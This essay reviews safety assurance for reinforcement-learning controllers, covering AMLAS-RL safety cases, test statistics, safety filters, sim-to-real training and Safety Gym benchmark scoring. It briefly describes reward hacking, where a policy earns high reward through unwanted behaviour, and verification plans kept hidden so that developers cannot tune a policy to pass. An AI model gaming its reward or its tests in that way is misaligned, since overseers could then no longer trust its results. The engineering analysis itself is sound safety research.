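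Doubt about the argument is different from residual risk. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, calls this doubt *assurance uncertainty* and locates it in the context, evidence and inferences. The workshop may turn out to have a furnace (context), the gauge in the burst test may have been faulty (evidence), or strong walls and a valve may not be enough (inference). Engineers call the remaining gaps *assurance deficits*. A deficit means the stated risk may be wrong, but it does not make the canister more likely to burst.

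### AMLAS-RL stage by stage

AMLAS was written for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six stages of AMLAS to reinforcement learning to produce AMLAS-RL. The paper's example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. Eight zones could damage its cargo, and a collision with the one obstacle ends the mission.

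In the first stage, engineers describe the system and its operating environment and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through the ways a system might deviate from its intended behaviour, found that about 20 time steps in the unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. Collisions matter mainly because staff may get hurt recovering a damaged vehicle. The team required the vehicle to reach its goal with probability at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.

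The second stage translates these requirements into terms the learning engineers can use. For a network that detects pedestrians, this might mean a maximum rate of missed detections. A policy is harder to specify this way because whether an action is safe can depend on what follows it, so Imrie and colleagues judge whole sequences of actions. Since their policy has full control of the vehicle, they leave the three requirements unchanged. But they tell the engineers that the limits on zones and collisions conflict with reaching the goal, which helps the engineers choose between a penalty and a CMDP.

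The third stage concerns data, which for reinforcement learning usually means the simulator. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the whole operating environment and give the policy the same kind of inputs as the real sensors do. Training must also visit the important states often enough. The team then writes plans for training and for the developers' own tests, while a separate group writes the verification plan. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the system, so they cannot tune the policy to pass.

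In the fourth stage, the developers design the reward, train the policy and log their choices. The example policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The log matters because of *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets a high reward through unwanted behaviour. If this happens, the engineers may have to go back and write better requirements.

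In the fifth stage, the independent group verifies the trained policy, concentrating on potentially dangerous situations. It ran 500 missions with random positions and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also recorded 5,000 missions, used them to estimate the transition probabilities of a simplified Markov model, and analysed that model with the program PRISM.

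The sixth stage tests the policy inside the complete system, including what happens before and after the drive. Engineers log the sequence of states leading up to each error, because the action that causes a crash may come many steps before it. After reading the log, they might decide to add a shield. They might also find that the vehicle has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some cargo.

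### What the vehicle example shows

The vehicle never reached the sixth stage.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification tests | Tests near the obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions reaching the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

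Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails two of them when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to the third stage. This finding is the best argument for their method, because the developers' policy had passed 1,000 random trials and an independent group still found a weakness by asking where the policy might be dangerous.

The evidence for the individual requirements is much weaker than it appears in the table. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests report an average. The average of 15.5 would be the same if 74% of missions spent 21 steps in unsafe zones, breaking the limit, and the rest spent none. The documentation did not prevent this confusion between a limit on the expected total and a limit on every run. The developers could have fixed it by reporting the share of missions above 20 steps.

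Sampling error makes it unclear whether the system meets the first requirement. With 304 successes in 500 missions, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 56% to 65%. The result near the obstacle, 144 successes in 250, is also compatible with a true rate of 60%, yet the first result counted as a pass and the second as a failure. The collision rate in random missions is clearly below 10%, but near the obstacle the data cannot exclude a rate of 11%.

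The Markov model adds less than the term "model checking" implies. Its probabilities come from simulated missions, so its results include sampling error and any error from the simplification. It cannot provide the kind of proof that a shield has.

The requirements also need their own supporting argument. Suppose the vehicle makes 50 deliveries a day, collides in 10% of them and has to be recovered each time, and one recovery in 10,000 injures a worker. There would be 1,825 recoveries a year and an injury about every five and a half years. Someone has to decide whether that is tolerable, and Imrie and colleagues give no such calculation for their 10%. AMLAS assumes that the requirements it receives are correct, so the evidence for them has to come from the wider safety case.

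The example therefore shows that engineers can follow the process for a learned policy and that doing so can expose a dangerous weakness. It does not show that the process leads to a safe machine, because all the work was done in a simulator that the team treated as a perfect copy of the vehicle and its surroundings. Imrie and colleagues plan a version with a physical robot, and they cite earlier work that applied three of the AMLAS stages to a small physical car after it had been developed.

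### An argument for a policy with a safety filter

Suppose the delivery vehicle is a factory cart with a top speed of 4 m/s, and engineers add a safety filter that brakes whenever the policy's action would leave too little room to stop. The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², so stopping from top speed takes up to 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m. A delay of up to 0.2 s before the brakes act adds up to 0.8 m, and the distance sensor may be wrong by 0.3 m. At top speed, the filter must therefore require 5.1 m of clear path.

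The top claim is that the cart is acceptably safe for carrying goods in one dry hall. One hazard is a collision with a stationary person or object in its path. The cart must therefore stop in time in all but a stated small share of encounters. The argument that it meets this requirement has five parts.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's rule always leaves room to stop if the model holds | Induction proof and a check of the code | A mistake in either |
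| The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² | Tests with a full load and worn brakes | Oil on the floor |
| The sensor detects every obstacle early enough, to within 0.3 m | Trials with people and objects found in the hall | An object unlike those in the trials, such as a glass panel |
| The brakes act within 0.2 s | Timing tests with the processor under full load | A rare overload |
| The cart stays in the dry hall and below 4 m/s | Speed limiter, barriers and floor inspections | A leaking roof |

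The proof covers only the first row. Suppose testing suggests that the sensor misses one obstacle in 10,000, while late braking and weak brakes each affect one encounter in 100,000. By Boole's inequality, the chance of a failed stop is at most 0.00012 per encounter. With 50 encounters a day, a stop could fail as often as once every 167 days. Five-sixths of this bound comes from the sensor, so a better proof or a better policy would hardly change it.

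None of these claims is about the neural network, so the engineers do not have to explain its decisions. But this holds only if the filter covers every hazard. If cargo can fall off in a sharp turn, the proof about collisions does not help, and the engineers must either add a rule to the filter or show that the policy rarely turns so sharply. The filter can also create hazards, since emergency braking might throw the cargo forward. No theorem can show that the list of hazards is complete, so the engineers have to rely on hazard studies, records of past accidents and the experience of people who work in the hall.

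The safety case needs a separate argument for conditions outside the operational design domain. On a wet floor the filter may brake too late, so some part of the system must detect the water and slow the cart before the cart reaches it. Bragg and Habli's outline of a safety argument for reinforcement learning separates the claim that a system is safe in its present configuration from claims that it can safely change its behaviour, safely move to a fail-safe state, and remain safe in that state. For example, a stopped cart is usually safe, but it is unsafe if it blocks an emergency exit.

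Troubitsyna and colleagues report that protecting learned components with conventional ones looks promising in all the industries represented at their seminar. They also warn that this approach loses much of the benefit of learning, that simple rules may not work as monitors for some components, and that designers still lack principles for deciding which is right when a monitor and a learned component disagree.

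### How much testing can show

Testing the whole machine seems simpler than arguing about its parts, but it takes an impractical number of trials when failures must be very rare. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

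p ≤ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the engineers need about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. If the target is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, they need 30 million hours without one, which would take a fleet of 100 carts about 34 years of continuous operation.

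The rule also requires independent trials under the conditions of actual use, with the same software throughout, so strictly speaking each new version needs a new count. Thirty thousand images of the same cardboard box are not 30,000 independent tests of a sensor. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe companies that drive a certain distance with a safety driver and use the result to justify driving further without one. A single crash undermines such statistics, and the manufacturer may then argue that the crash was not the vehicle's fault or that the next software version has fixed the problem.

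Test results can mislead even when they include some failures. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) report experiments in which single-number estimates tended to overstate a learned model's performance. They recommend calculating a range for the true performance instead.

A safety case divides this problem into smaller ones. Engineers can test the cart's brakes thousands of times on the worst permitted floor, or show the sensor 30,000 varied obstacles, much sooner than they could observe 30,000 real emergencies. The seminar report describes using the safety case to set an initial probability that a claim is true, then raising or lowering it with data from operation. The result still depends on the initial probability, which is hard to justify for a new kind of system. Dividing the problem also assumes that the parts fail independently, but water on the floor, for instance,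 could both weaken the brakes and confuse the distance sensor with reflections.

### Paperwork, judgement and the missing pass mark

Critics can object that a safety case rewards developers for producing documents, and the AMLAS-RL example partly supports this objection. As printed, its reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The formulas for the model checker swap the labels for reaching the goal and colliding, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The test results suggest that the software was correct in both places. But reviewers of a safety case rely on these documents, which can be complete and still contain serious errors.

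A good safety case makes claims that later events can refute. Troubitsyna and colleagues want developers to keep updating safety cases with operating data, and want compliance with standards to mean more than ticking off requirements. If the factory's engineers claim that the sensor misses at most one obstacle in 10,000 and the log shows three misses in the first 5,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly false and the cart should stop operating. This works only if somebody keeps the log and has the authority to stop the cart.

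The dependence on judgement is harder to remove. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* acknowledges that it is often unclear what level of residual risk an argument has established, and that the answer may rest on expert opinion. It reports that industry has not agreed on which methods are sufficient for evaluating a learned function. Some researchers doubt that anyone can make a convincing case for something as complex as detecting obstacles with a camera. The paper recommends a second argument, alongside the safety argument, that gives reasons to trust each piece of context, evidence and inference. Some methods quantify that trust, but their inputs are also subjective.

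The other three positions also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the cost limit in a CMDP, the bounds on disturbances in a filter's model and the bound B in SBSRL. A safety case makes these choices explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. However, experts who share a mistaken assumption will not discover the mistake just by writing the assumption down.

A safety case also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. AMLAS describes how to argue that a component meets its requirements but does not say what failure rate to require. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the road-vehicle guidance ISO/PAS 8800 for a similar gap, because it assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for its learned parts. Safety engineers say that society should decide what risk is tolerable. Common principles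 are to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or to make a new system at least as safe as the one it replaces. Bragg and Habli add that the decision should consider who bears the risks and who benefits.

This answer is right about who should decide, but it gives developers no numerical target to design for. Setting one would not fully solve the problem, because under the 3/n rule a very low failure rate is almost impossible to confirm by testing alone. Two competent assessors can still read the same safety case and disagree about whether to approve the machine.

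### Whether general standards cover reinforcement learning

The general guidance on artificial intelligence in safety functions covers reinforcement learning only briefly. The report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted states that mature international standards for functional safety do not deal with artificial intelligence, and that some forbid it. For reward hacking, the report suggests an independent system that checks whether the learner has earned its reward. For safe exploration, it warns that a learner experimenting with a dangerous process must be properly disconnected from it, but it offers no method for exploring safely.

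Its example classification scheme allows artificial intelligence that forms part of a safety function, or can influence one, to learn only during development. A policy that engineers train in a simulator and then freeze could qualify if they can find suitable methods for verifying it.

A policy that keeps learning behind a safety filter is a borderline case. The scheme's example of indirect influence is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learning policy changes how often its filter has to act, so on this reading it would have to stop learning before it enters service. Methods such as SBSRL, which learn on the real machine, would then need a separate justification for the learning phase.

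A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of artificial intelligence unless otherwise stated, and includes details on machine learning. That scope includes reinforcement learning, but the series may not offer guidance specific to it. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

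Guidance for particular industries can be narrower. A machinery report from ISO (2021) leaves out safety systems that use artificial intelligence. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning and that the agency will extend them to reinforcement learning later.

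## Whether training must be safe, and what checking actions costs

If a standard lets a system learn only before it enters service, developers still have to decide where it should learn. Crashes in a simulator waste only computing time, but even one on a factory floor may injure somebody.

### Training in simulators and on real machines

Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 that reinforcement learning would move from simulators to the real world, because many problems, especially those involving people, would be impossible to simulate accurately enough. They therefore want constraints to hold throughout training, and they recommend judging a method partly by its *cost rate*, the average cost over all of training. If a learner crashes during its first 10,000 episodes and never crashes again, its final policy is safe but its cost rate is poor. Wagner and colleagues, who train in simulation,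 require only that the final policy be safe and leave safe exploration out of scope.

Recent work on hardware combines the two approaches. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three machines. An arm had to find, grasp and lift a cube using camera images, a four-legged robot had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park at a given spot. All three trained in simulation first, because learning from scratch on a real robot would be slow and probably very unsafe. They then continued learning on the hardware. According to the paper, most robot systems still learn only in a simulator or from recorded data.

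The results support Ray and colleagues' doubts about simulators. All three policies solved their tasks in simulation but did worse on the real machines. The arm found the cube but often failed to lift it, partly because the simulator did not reproduce the contact between gripper and cube. After about ten minutes of further training, including time for resets, the arm succeeded almost every time.

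The runs also show that a good starting policy can get worse as it learns. The robots used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method in which one network, the *actor*, chooses actions and another, the *critic*, predicts future reward. A critic from the simulator makes some errors on the real robot. If it predicts too much reward for an action, the actor chooses that action more often, which can take the robot into states where the critic is even less accurate.

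To slow this spiral, As and colleagues update the actor only once for every 20 critic updates, and by smaller amounts. If each update removes a tenth of the critic's remaining error, 90% is left after one update but only 12% after 20. When they updated the actor as often as the critic, none of the three robots improved.

This method makes learning more stable but does not guarantee safety. Its objective includes no safety cost, and people still had to reset the robots and keep them safe. SBSRL's race car learned under a cost limit, but it started from a policy already made safe. In these experiments, real-world training is a short final stage after simulation, which is a smaller shift than Ray and colleagues expected. A person standing by may be enough protection when a robot arm lifts a cube, but with a full-size car in traffic, the designer must either make every intermediate policy safe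 or stop learning before the car leaves the simulator.

### How a filter changes the training data

A safety filter could protect the machine during this final stage if the filter's model is accurate. The usual objection is that filters harm learning, and they do change the data the learner records. For each step, a learner normally stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the policy proposes holding the car's speed and the filter brakes instead, there are two actions the learner could record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step, all of which use the next state that actually followed.

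| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Hold speed | Reward for braking |
| Proposed action with penalty | Hold speed | Reward for braking, minus a penalty |
| Executed action | Brake | Reward for braking |
| Both | One entry with "hold speed" and one with "brake" | With the penalty for "hold speed", without it for "brake" |

Storing the executed action correctly records that the car braked, but *on-policy* methods such as PPO assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data, and this policy chose to hold speed. Storing the proposed action avoids that problem but teaches the learner that holding speed slows the car down. *Off-policy* methods such as SAC can learn from actions that another controller chose, so the executed action suits them better.

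A filter also changes which actions the learner tries. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the learner tries the edge far more often than the middle. Replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions spreads the trials evenly. This helps exploration but makes it harder for the learner to concentrate on actions it has already learned are good.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) analyses a further effect called *action aliasing*, in which projection maps different unsafe actions to the same safe one. Suppose a car can safely brake at 2.5 to 5 m/s², and 3 m/s² is best for the task. If the policy proposes braking at 0, 1 or 2 m/s², projection changes each proposal to 2.5 m/s², and the car earns the same reward. An accurate critic therefore gives all three proposals the same value, so the actor's updates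 don't favour 2 over 0. The policy can keep proposing unsafe actions and never learn that 3 m/s² is better.

A penalty can solve this problem. If it equals the square of the correction, the penalties for the three proposals are 6.25, 2.25 and 0.25, so the learner moves towards the safe range. Once it proposes safe actions, the ordinary reward can lead it to 3 m/s².

Aliasing does more damage when the filter is the last layer of the policy network, as in PS2-RL, than when the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. With the filter as the last layer, moving an unsafe proposal towards or away from the edge of the safe range doesn't change the executed action, so training gets no signal in that direction, regardless of the critic. If the filter is instead part of the environment, even an inaccurate critic may still happen to push the policy in a useful direction.

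Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks. With TD3, whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state, several runs with the built-in filter failed to converge. Adding penalty terms fixed this, and with the better of the two terms, the built-in design did at least as well as the other design with a penalty. The built-in design took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For A2C, whose policy samples its actions and whose critic rates only states, the two designs produce identical updates.

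The designer again has to choose the size of a penalty. On a pendulum task, large penalties sometimes reduced the reward considerably, and on a navigation task every remedy slightly reduced A2C's reward. But the choice matters less than it does without a filter, because the filter still blocks unsafe actions even when a badly chosen penalty makes the machine perform worse.

### The Munich benchmark

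Krasowski and colleagues, from Althoff's group in Munich, measured these effects in simulations of balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a drone that has six state variables and moves only in a vertical plane. They compared replacement with a random safe action, projection and masking, using the same control-invariant set for each. They tested each method with five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) and ran every combination from ten random starting points.

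No filtered learner committed a violation, while the unfiltered ones still committed violations after training had converged. The filtered learners also earned more reward at the start of training and converged about as fast or faster. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of permitted actions leaves less to explore.

On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. For changed actions, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with either replacement or projection, and it beat the average of the unfiltered learners. A constant penalty was enough. Storing the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO. Replacement tends to change the action more, so the stored action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen.

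These results contradict the claim that filters always harm learning, but the tasks favour filters. The pendulum and the drone earn the most reward near a resting position in the middle of the safe set, so safety and performance rarely conflict. A robot that has to take the shortest path around an obstacle would earn the most near the edge of the safe set, where the filter intervenes. As in the PS2-RL experiments, the simulated drone also behaved as the filter's model allowed, so the results do not show how well the filter works when its model is wrong. Krasowski and colleagues call for comparisons on more complex tasks.

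### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a filter does not reduce the performance that a safe learner can eventually reach. Their *perfect* filter φ is the ideal case that Hsu and colleagues describe. It replaces an action with a safe one only if some possible outcome of the original action lies outside the largest control-invariant set.

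Under the theorem, learning with such a filter has three properties. Every run stays safe, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm proven to converge on ordinary problems also converges with the filter. And if a policy trained with the filter has an expected return within ε of the best achievable with the filter, the policy and filter together have an expected return within ε of that of the best policy that never causes a violation.

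The first claim follows from the induction argument for safety filters. The second follows from treating the filter as part of the environment. The learner then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply.

The third claim compares two equations for the best expected return V(s) from a state s. With the filter, it satisfies

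V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. For a learner that chooses only among safe actions, it satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

The filter blocks every unsafe action and lets every safe one through, so both maxima cover the same set of executed actions and the two equations are equivalent. They have only one solution, because applying the right-hand side shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its size, and γ is below 1. The best return is therefore the same in both problems.

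For example, suppose that braking at 3 m/s² leads to a total reward of 10, full braking leads to 7, and the filter replaces "hold speed" with full braking. The three proposals then lead to total rewards of 10, 7 and 7. The highest is 10, the same as if the learner had known from the start that holding speed was forbidden.

### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists and the designer has it. This requires knowing the largest safe set exactly, which is infeasible for most robots. If the model includes Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, a very large disturbance could cause a failure after any action, so no action counts as safe. The designer therefore has to assume a firm bound on the noise.

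Each training episode must start in the safe set, since no filter can prevent a crash if the car starts too close to an obstacle to stop. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) ensure this by drawing a starting state at random, checking whether a predictive filter can find a safe plan from it, and drawing again if not.

The environment, the reward and the filter must also stay the same over time. This excludes filters that widen their safe region as data come in, and brakes that wear out, unless the model already allows for the wear. The remaining conditions are mild. Rewards must be bounded, at least one safe state must exist, and the sets and functions must be regular enough for the probabilities to be well defined.

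Finally, the learning algorithm has to meet the conditions of its own convergence proof while the filter is in place, which may include trying the available actions often enough. Such proofs exist for learners that store a separate value for every state and action, but generally not for the large neural networks that robots use. The theorem therefore does not rule out the aliasing problem. The best return is still available to the car that always brakes at 2.5 m/s², but its learner is not guaranteed to find it.

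So the theorem shows that checking every action need not lower the best performance a safe policy can achieve. An unsafe policy may still get more reward, and the theorem does not show how long learning takes or how much an imperfect filter lowers performance.

### Experiments with learned filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium with a simulated two-wheel-drive car. In Goal, the car drives to a fixed target without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside such a wall. Each observation has 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute an exact safe set, so the researchers trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is.

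They built two filters from these networks. The *value-based* filter accepts an action if the network rates it safe. The *rollout-based* filter works like model predictive shielding, with the learned policy as the fallback. It accepts an action only if the simulated car then comes almost to a stop within about 100 steps without a violation, so it is valid even if the networks are poor.

The comparison included CPO and a version of SAC whose only protection was ending an episode after a violation. Each method trained from five random starting points, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some because its network makes errors, but it had fewer than SAC or CPO.

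On Goal, both filtered learners matched SAC. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps, but caught up when it trained until it converged. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed makes an unfiltered learner hit the wall, while a filtered one spends its time on useful laps.

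The filters did not reduce performance in these tasks, but the conditions were favourable. The wall and pillars never moved, while Safety Gym's standard tasks change the layout in every episode. A stationary car was always safe, so stopping provided an easy safe final state. A car stopped in the middle of a motorway would not be safe. The rollout-based filter also used the simulator itself to make predictions, so they matched the car's actual behaviour.

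The violation count excludes the training of the fallback policy, which took two million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal task. That training probably included many collisions, which would count on a real car. The experiments also do not test the theorem's exact claim, because neither filter was perfect and SAC's return is not necessarily the best safe return.

### Over-cautious filters and filters added after training

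An over-cautious filter permanently lowers the reward a learner can earn. If the filter in the braking example also rejects 3 m/s² and replaces it with full braking, all three proposals lead to a total reward of 7. More training cannot recover the lost 3, because the learner never sees what happens after braking at 3 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a car learns to stand at the side of the road forever. PS2-RL's drone showed a milder loss, with a position error more than twice as large under the more restrictive, hand-designed backup policy.

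Adding a filter only after training can also reduce performance. A policy trained without the filter may keep triggering it, which causes jerky motion, or *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues showed this with a small drone that had learned to follow a path without a filter and followed it poorly once the filter was switched on. A drone trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. In their experiments, using the filter during training also removed violations and reduced the data needed. Penalties proportional to the squared size of the correction worked best.

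*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) shows that a safety filter added after training can keep a car safe but prevent it from completing its task. Jun and Joa combined four policies, one for each of four parking spaces, and then added a filter. A conventional filter followed the most likely of the four manoeuvres. When a wall blocked that route, the car stopped safely in front of it and did not reach a space in any of 50 runs. Their filter evaluates all four manoeuvres at once and searches for a likely path that is also safe. In 100 runs with a two-second planning horizon, half of them with the wall, the car reached a space 99 times and the filter never caused a collision. A filter added after training therefore does not have to ruin performance if the policy offers alternative manoeuvres.

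Jun and Joa also prove a bound on the reward lost to a late filter. Like CPO's bound, which has the same form, it can be many times the largest possible total reward. The bound grows with the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the filtered and original policies. If the filter outputs one definite action in each state while the original policy samples from a continuous range, that divergence is infinite and the bound gives no information.

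Designers therefore have a reason to train with the filter on if the machine will use it later, even when they train entirely in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. But the policy may then come to depend on the filter, as PS2-RL's drone did.

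## What the benchmarks assume and what their scores show

Researchers compare safe learning methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with fixed scoring rules. Many of the published results for CPO, Lagrangian methods, SB-TRPO and learned filters come from Safety Gym and its successor, Safety Gymnasium. The meaning of a good score depends on what the designers count as a violation, how many violations they allow, and what happens to the robot after one.

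### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, which must be coordinated even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of target areas, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, and pushing a box into a series of target areas.

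The rooms contain several things to avoid. "Hazards" are circles on the floor that have no physical effect on the robot. Vases are small objects that it must not touch or move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and "gremlins" are moving objects. In the button tasks, pressing the wrong button is also a violation. The cost is 1 at any step where the robot commits a violation and 0 otherwise. The simulator randomises the layout for every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

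A violation does not end the episode, which always lasts 1,000 steps. With the usual limit of 25 on the expected total cost, a policy can therefore pass while violating the rules on an average of 2.5% of its steps. At that rate, a controller would spend 90 seconds of every hour in violation. Ray and colleagues used this limit in their experiments, but their software sets no limit because they think the system designer should choose it. Other benchmarks have since adopted 25 as a convention.

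Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the final policy's average reward, its average total cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. They rank every policy that breaks the cost limit below every policy that meets it. Staying well below the limit improves the cost rate, but even a low rate can mean many violations. Point and Car train for 10 million steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a bad start can have little effect on the cost rate of a long training run, and that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

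Jiaming Ji and colleagues released Safety Gymnasium in 2023, with more robots and tasks. In its velocity tasks, a simulated runner or swimmer must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Some of these episodes can end early, which makes any total harder to interpret.

### How the tasks favour some positions

These tasks are better suited to a limit on expected total cost than to the alternatives. The simulator gives the learner a correct cost signal at every step, which is all that most CMDP methods need but not enough for a safety filter. The benchmark's designers have also already decided, sometimes arbitrarily, what counts as harm, which is a large part of a safety engineer's work. For example, knocking over a vase is a violation in the harder version of the target task but has no cost in the easier version.

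The benchmarks favour methods that learn from their violations, because a robot can enter a forbidden circle thousands of times and restart undamaged. Cautious learners such as SafeOpt and SBSRL would gain only a better cost rate from avoiding violations.

Averaging costs makes sense only if the robot can keep operating after a violation. If the first violation ended the episode, no episode could have a cost above 1, and every policy would satisfy a limit of 25. Different harms also count equally toward the total, so pressing the wrong button adds as much cost as hitting a moving object.

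Training and testing use the same physics and draw their layouts from the same distribution. This favours methods that rely on past data or a fixed model, including filters that use the simulator as their model. Ray and colleagues suggest moving a trained robot to a task with different safety requirements, but the standard score does not include this.

Filters also benefit from simple surroundings. The gremlins move, but they are not people who might stop, step aside or walk towards the robot, so the "freezing robot" problem hardly arises. The default distance sensor takes the positions of objects directly from the simulator and reports each kind of object separately, so the robot never has to distinguish a vase from a pillar. A safety case for a real machine would need evidence that it can make such distinctions.

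### What a cost limit lets through

Results from Wagner and colleagues show that an average reveals little about individual episodes. On a swimming task with a speed limit, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier averaged 6.3 unsafe steps per episode. That is a quarter of the usual limit on unsafe steps, but two episodes in three contained a violation. PPO with a multiplier averaged 22 on Car Circle, which also meets the limit. Only 14% of its episodes contained a violation, but those averaged about 157 unsafe steps each. The five training runs behind each figure differed widely, so a few bad runs may account for a large share of the unsafe steps.

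Wagner and colleagues trained these policies with a cost limit of zero. They also raised the limit to 15 for four existing methods: CPO, TRPO with a multiplier, C-TRPO (a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies), and RCPO (an early Lagrangian method). The table shows how the results changed on two of the four tasks. The safe reward counts every episode with a violation as zero.

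| Method | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Push: episodes without violation | Point Push: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 99% → 54% | 0.96 → 8.3 | 77% → 61% | −1.2 → 0.24 |
| C-TRPO | 97% → 69% | 0.54 → 11 | 83% → 58% | −1.4 → 0.48 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 81% → 44% | 11 → 6.8 | 78% → 64% | −0.49 → 0.29 |
| RCPO | 90% → 61% | 10 → 9.4 | 84% → 60% | −0.48 → 0.43 |

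On the swimming task, all four methods, including CPO, ended with violations in more than 99% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues conclude that on easier tasks, including Car Circle, the methods used the larger allowance and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward.

The loss of safety is clear, but the claim about reward is doubtful. On Car Circle, the safe reward of CPO and C-TRPO was much higher with a limit of 15 than with a limit of zero, even though far more of their episodes were unsafe and counted as zero. Dividing the safe reward by the share of safe episodes gives the approximate reward of a safe episode. With a limit of 15, this was about 15 or 16 for all four methods. With a limit of zero, it was 11 to 14 for RCPO and TRPO with a multiplier, but only about 1 for CPO and 0.6 for C-TRPO, whose robots mostly drove back and forth near the centre. The allowance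 apparently helped CPO and C-TRPO learn the task. On the swimming task, almost no episode was safe, so the safe reward had to fall to nearly zero and doesn't indicate whether the robot swam further.

The experiment therefore suggests that a limit above zero can help a learner that would otherwise avoid the task, but that a policy trained this way tends to keep committing the violations the limit allows after it has learned. A designer who wants per-step safety could loosen the limit early in training and tighten it later, but would still have to judge the finished policy by its violations.

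The same limit also affects tasks very differently. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires a cost of about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on the circle and velocity tasks. A limit of 25 therefore hardly constrains the circle and velocity tasks.

### Long runs of violations

Two policies with the same total cost can also differ in how long each violation lasts. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure of this for use during training. For each episode, the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is divided by the length of the episode. The measure takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages the worst tenth of these values over a third of the training period. A score of 0.5 means that, in the worst batches, the robot's longest continuous violation lasted half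 an episode on average.

They tested five methods on standard tasks and on a small task of their own, Circle2D. In Circle2D, the robot earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. It starts on the right, but the best safe route is a corridor that enters the circle from the left. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's rate was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. In a 50-step episode, those rates correspond to 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row.

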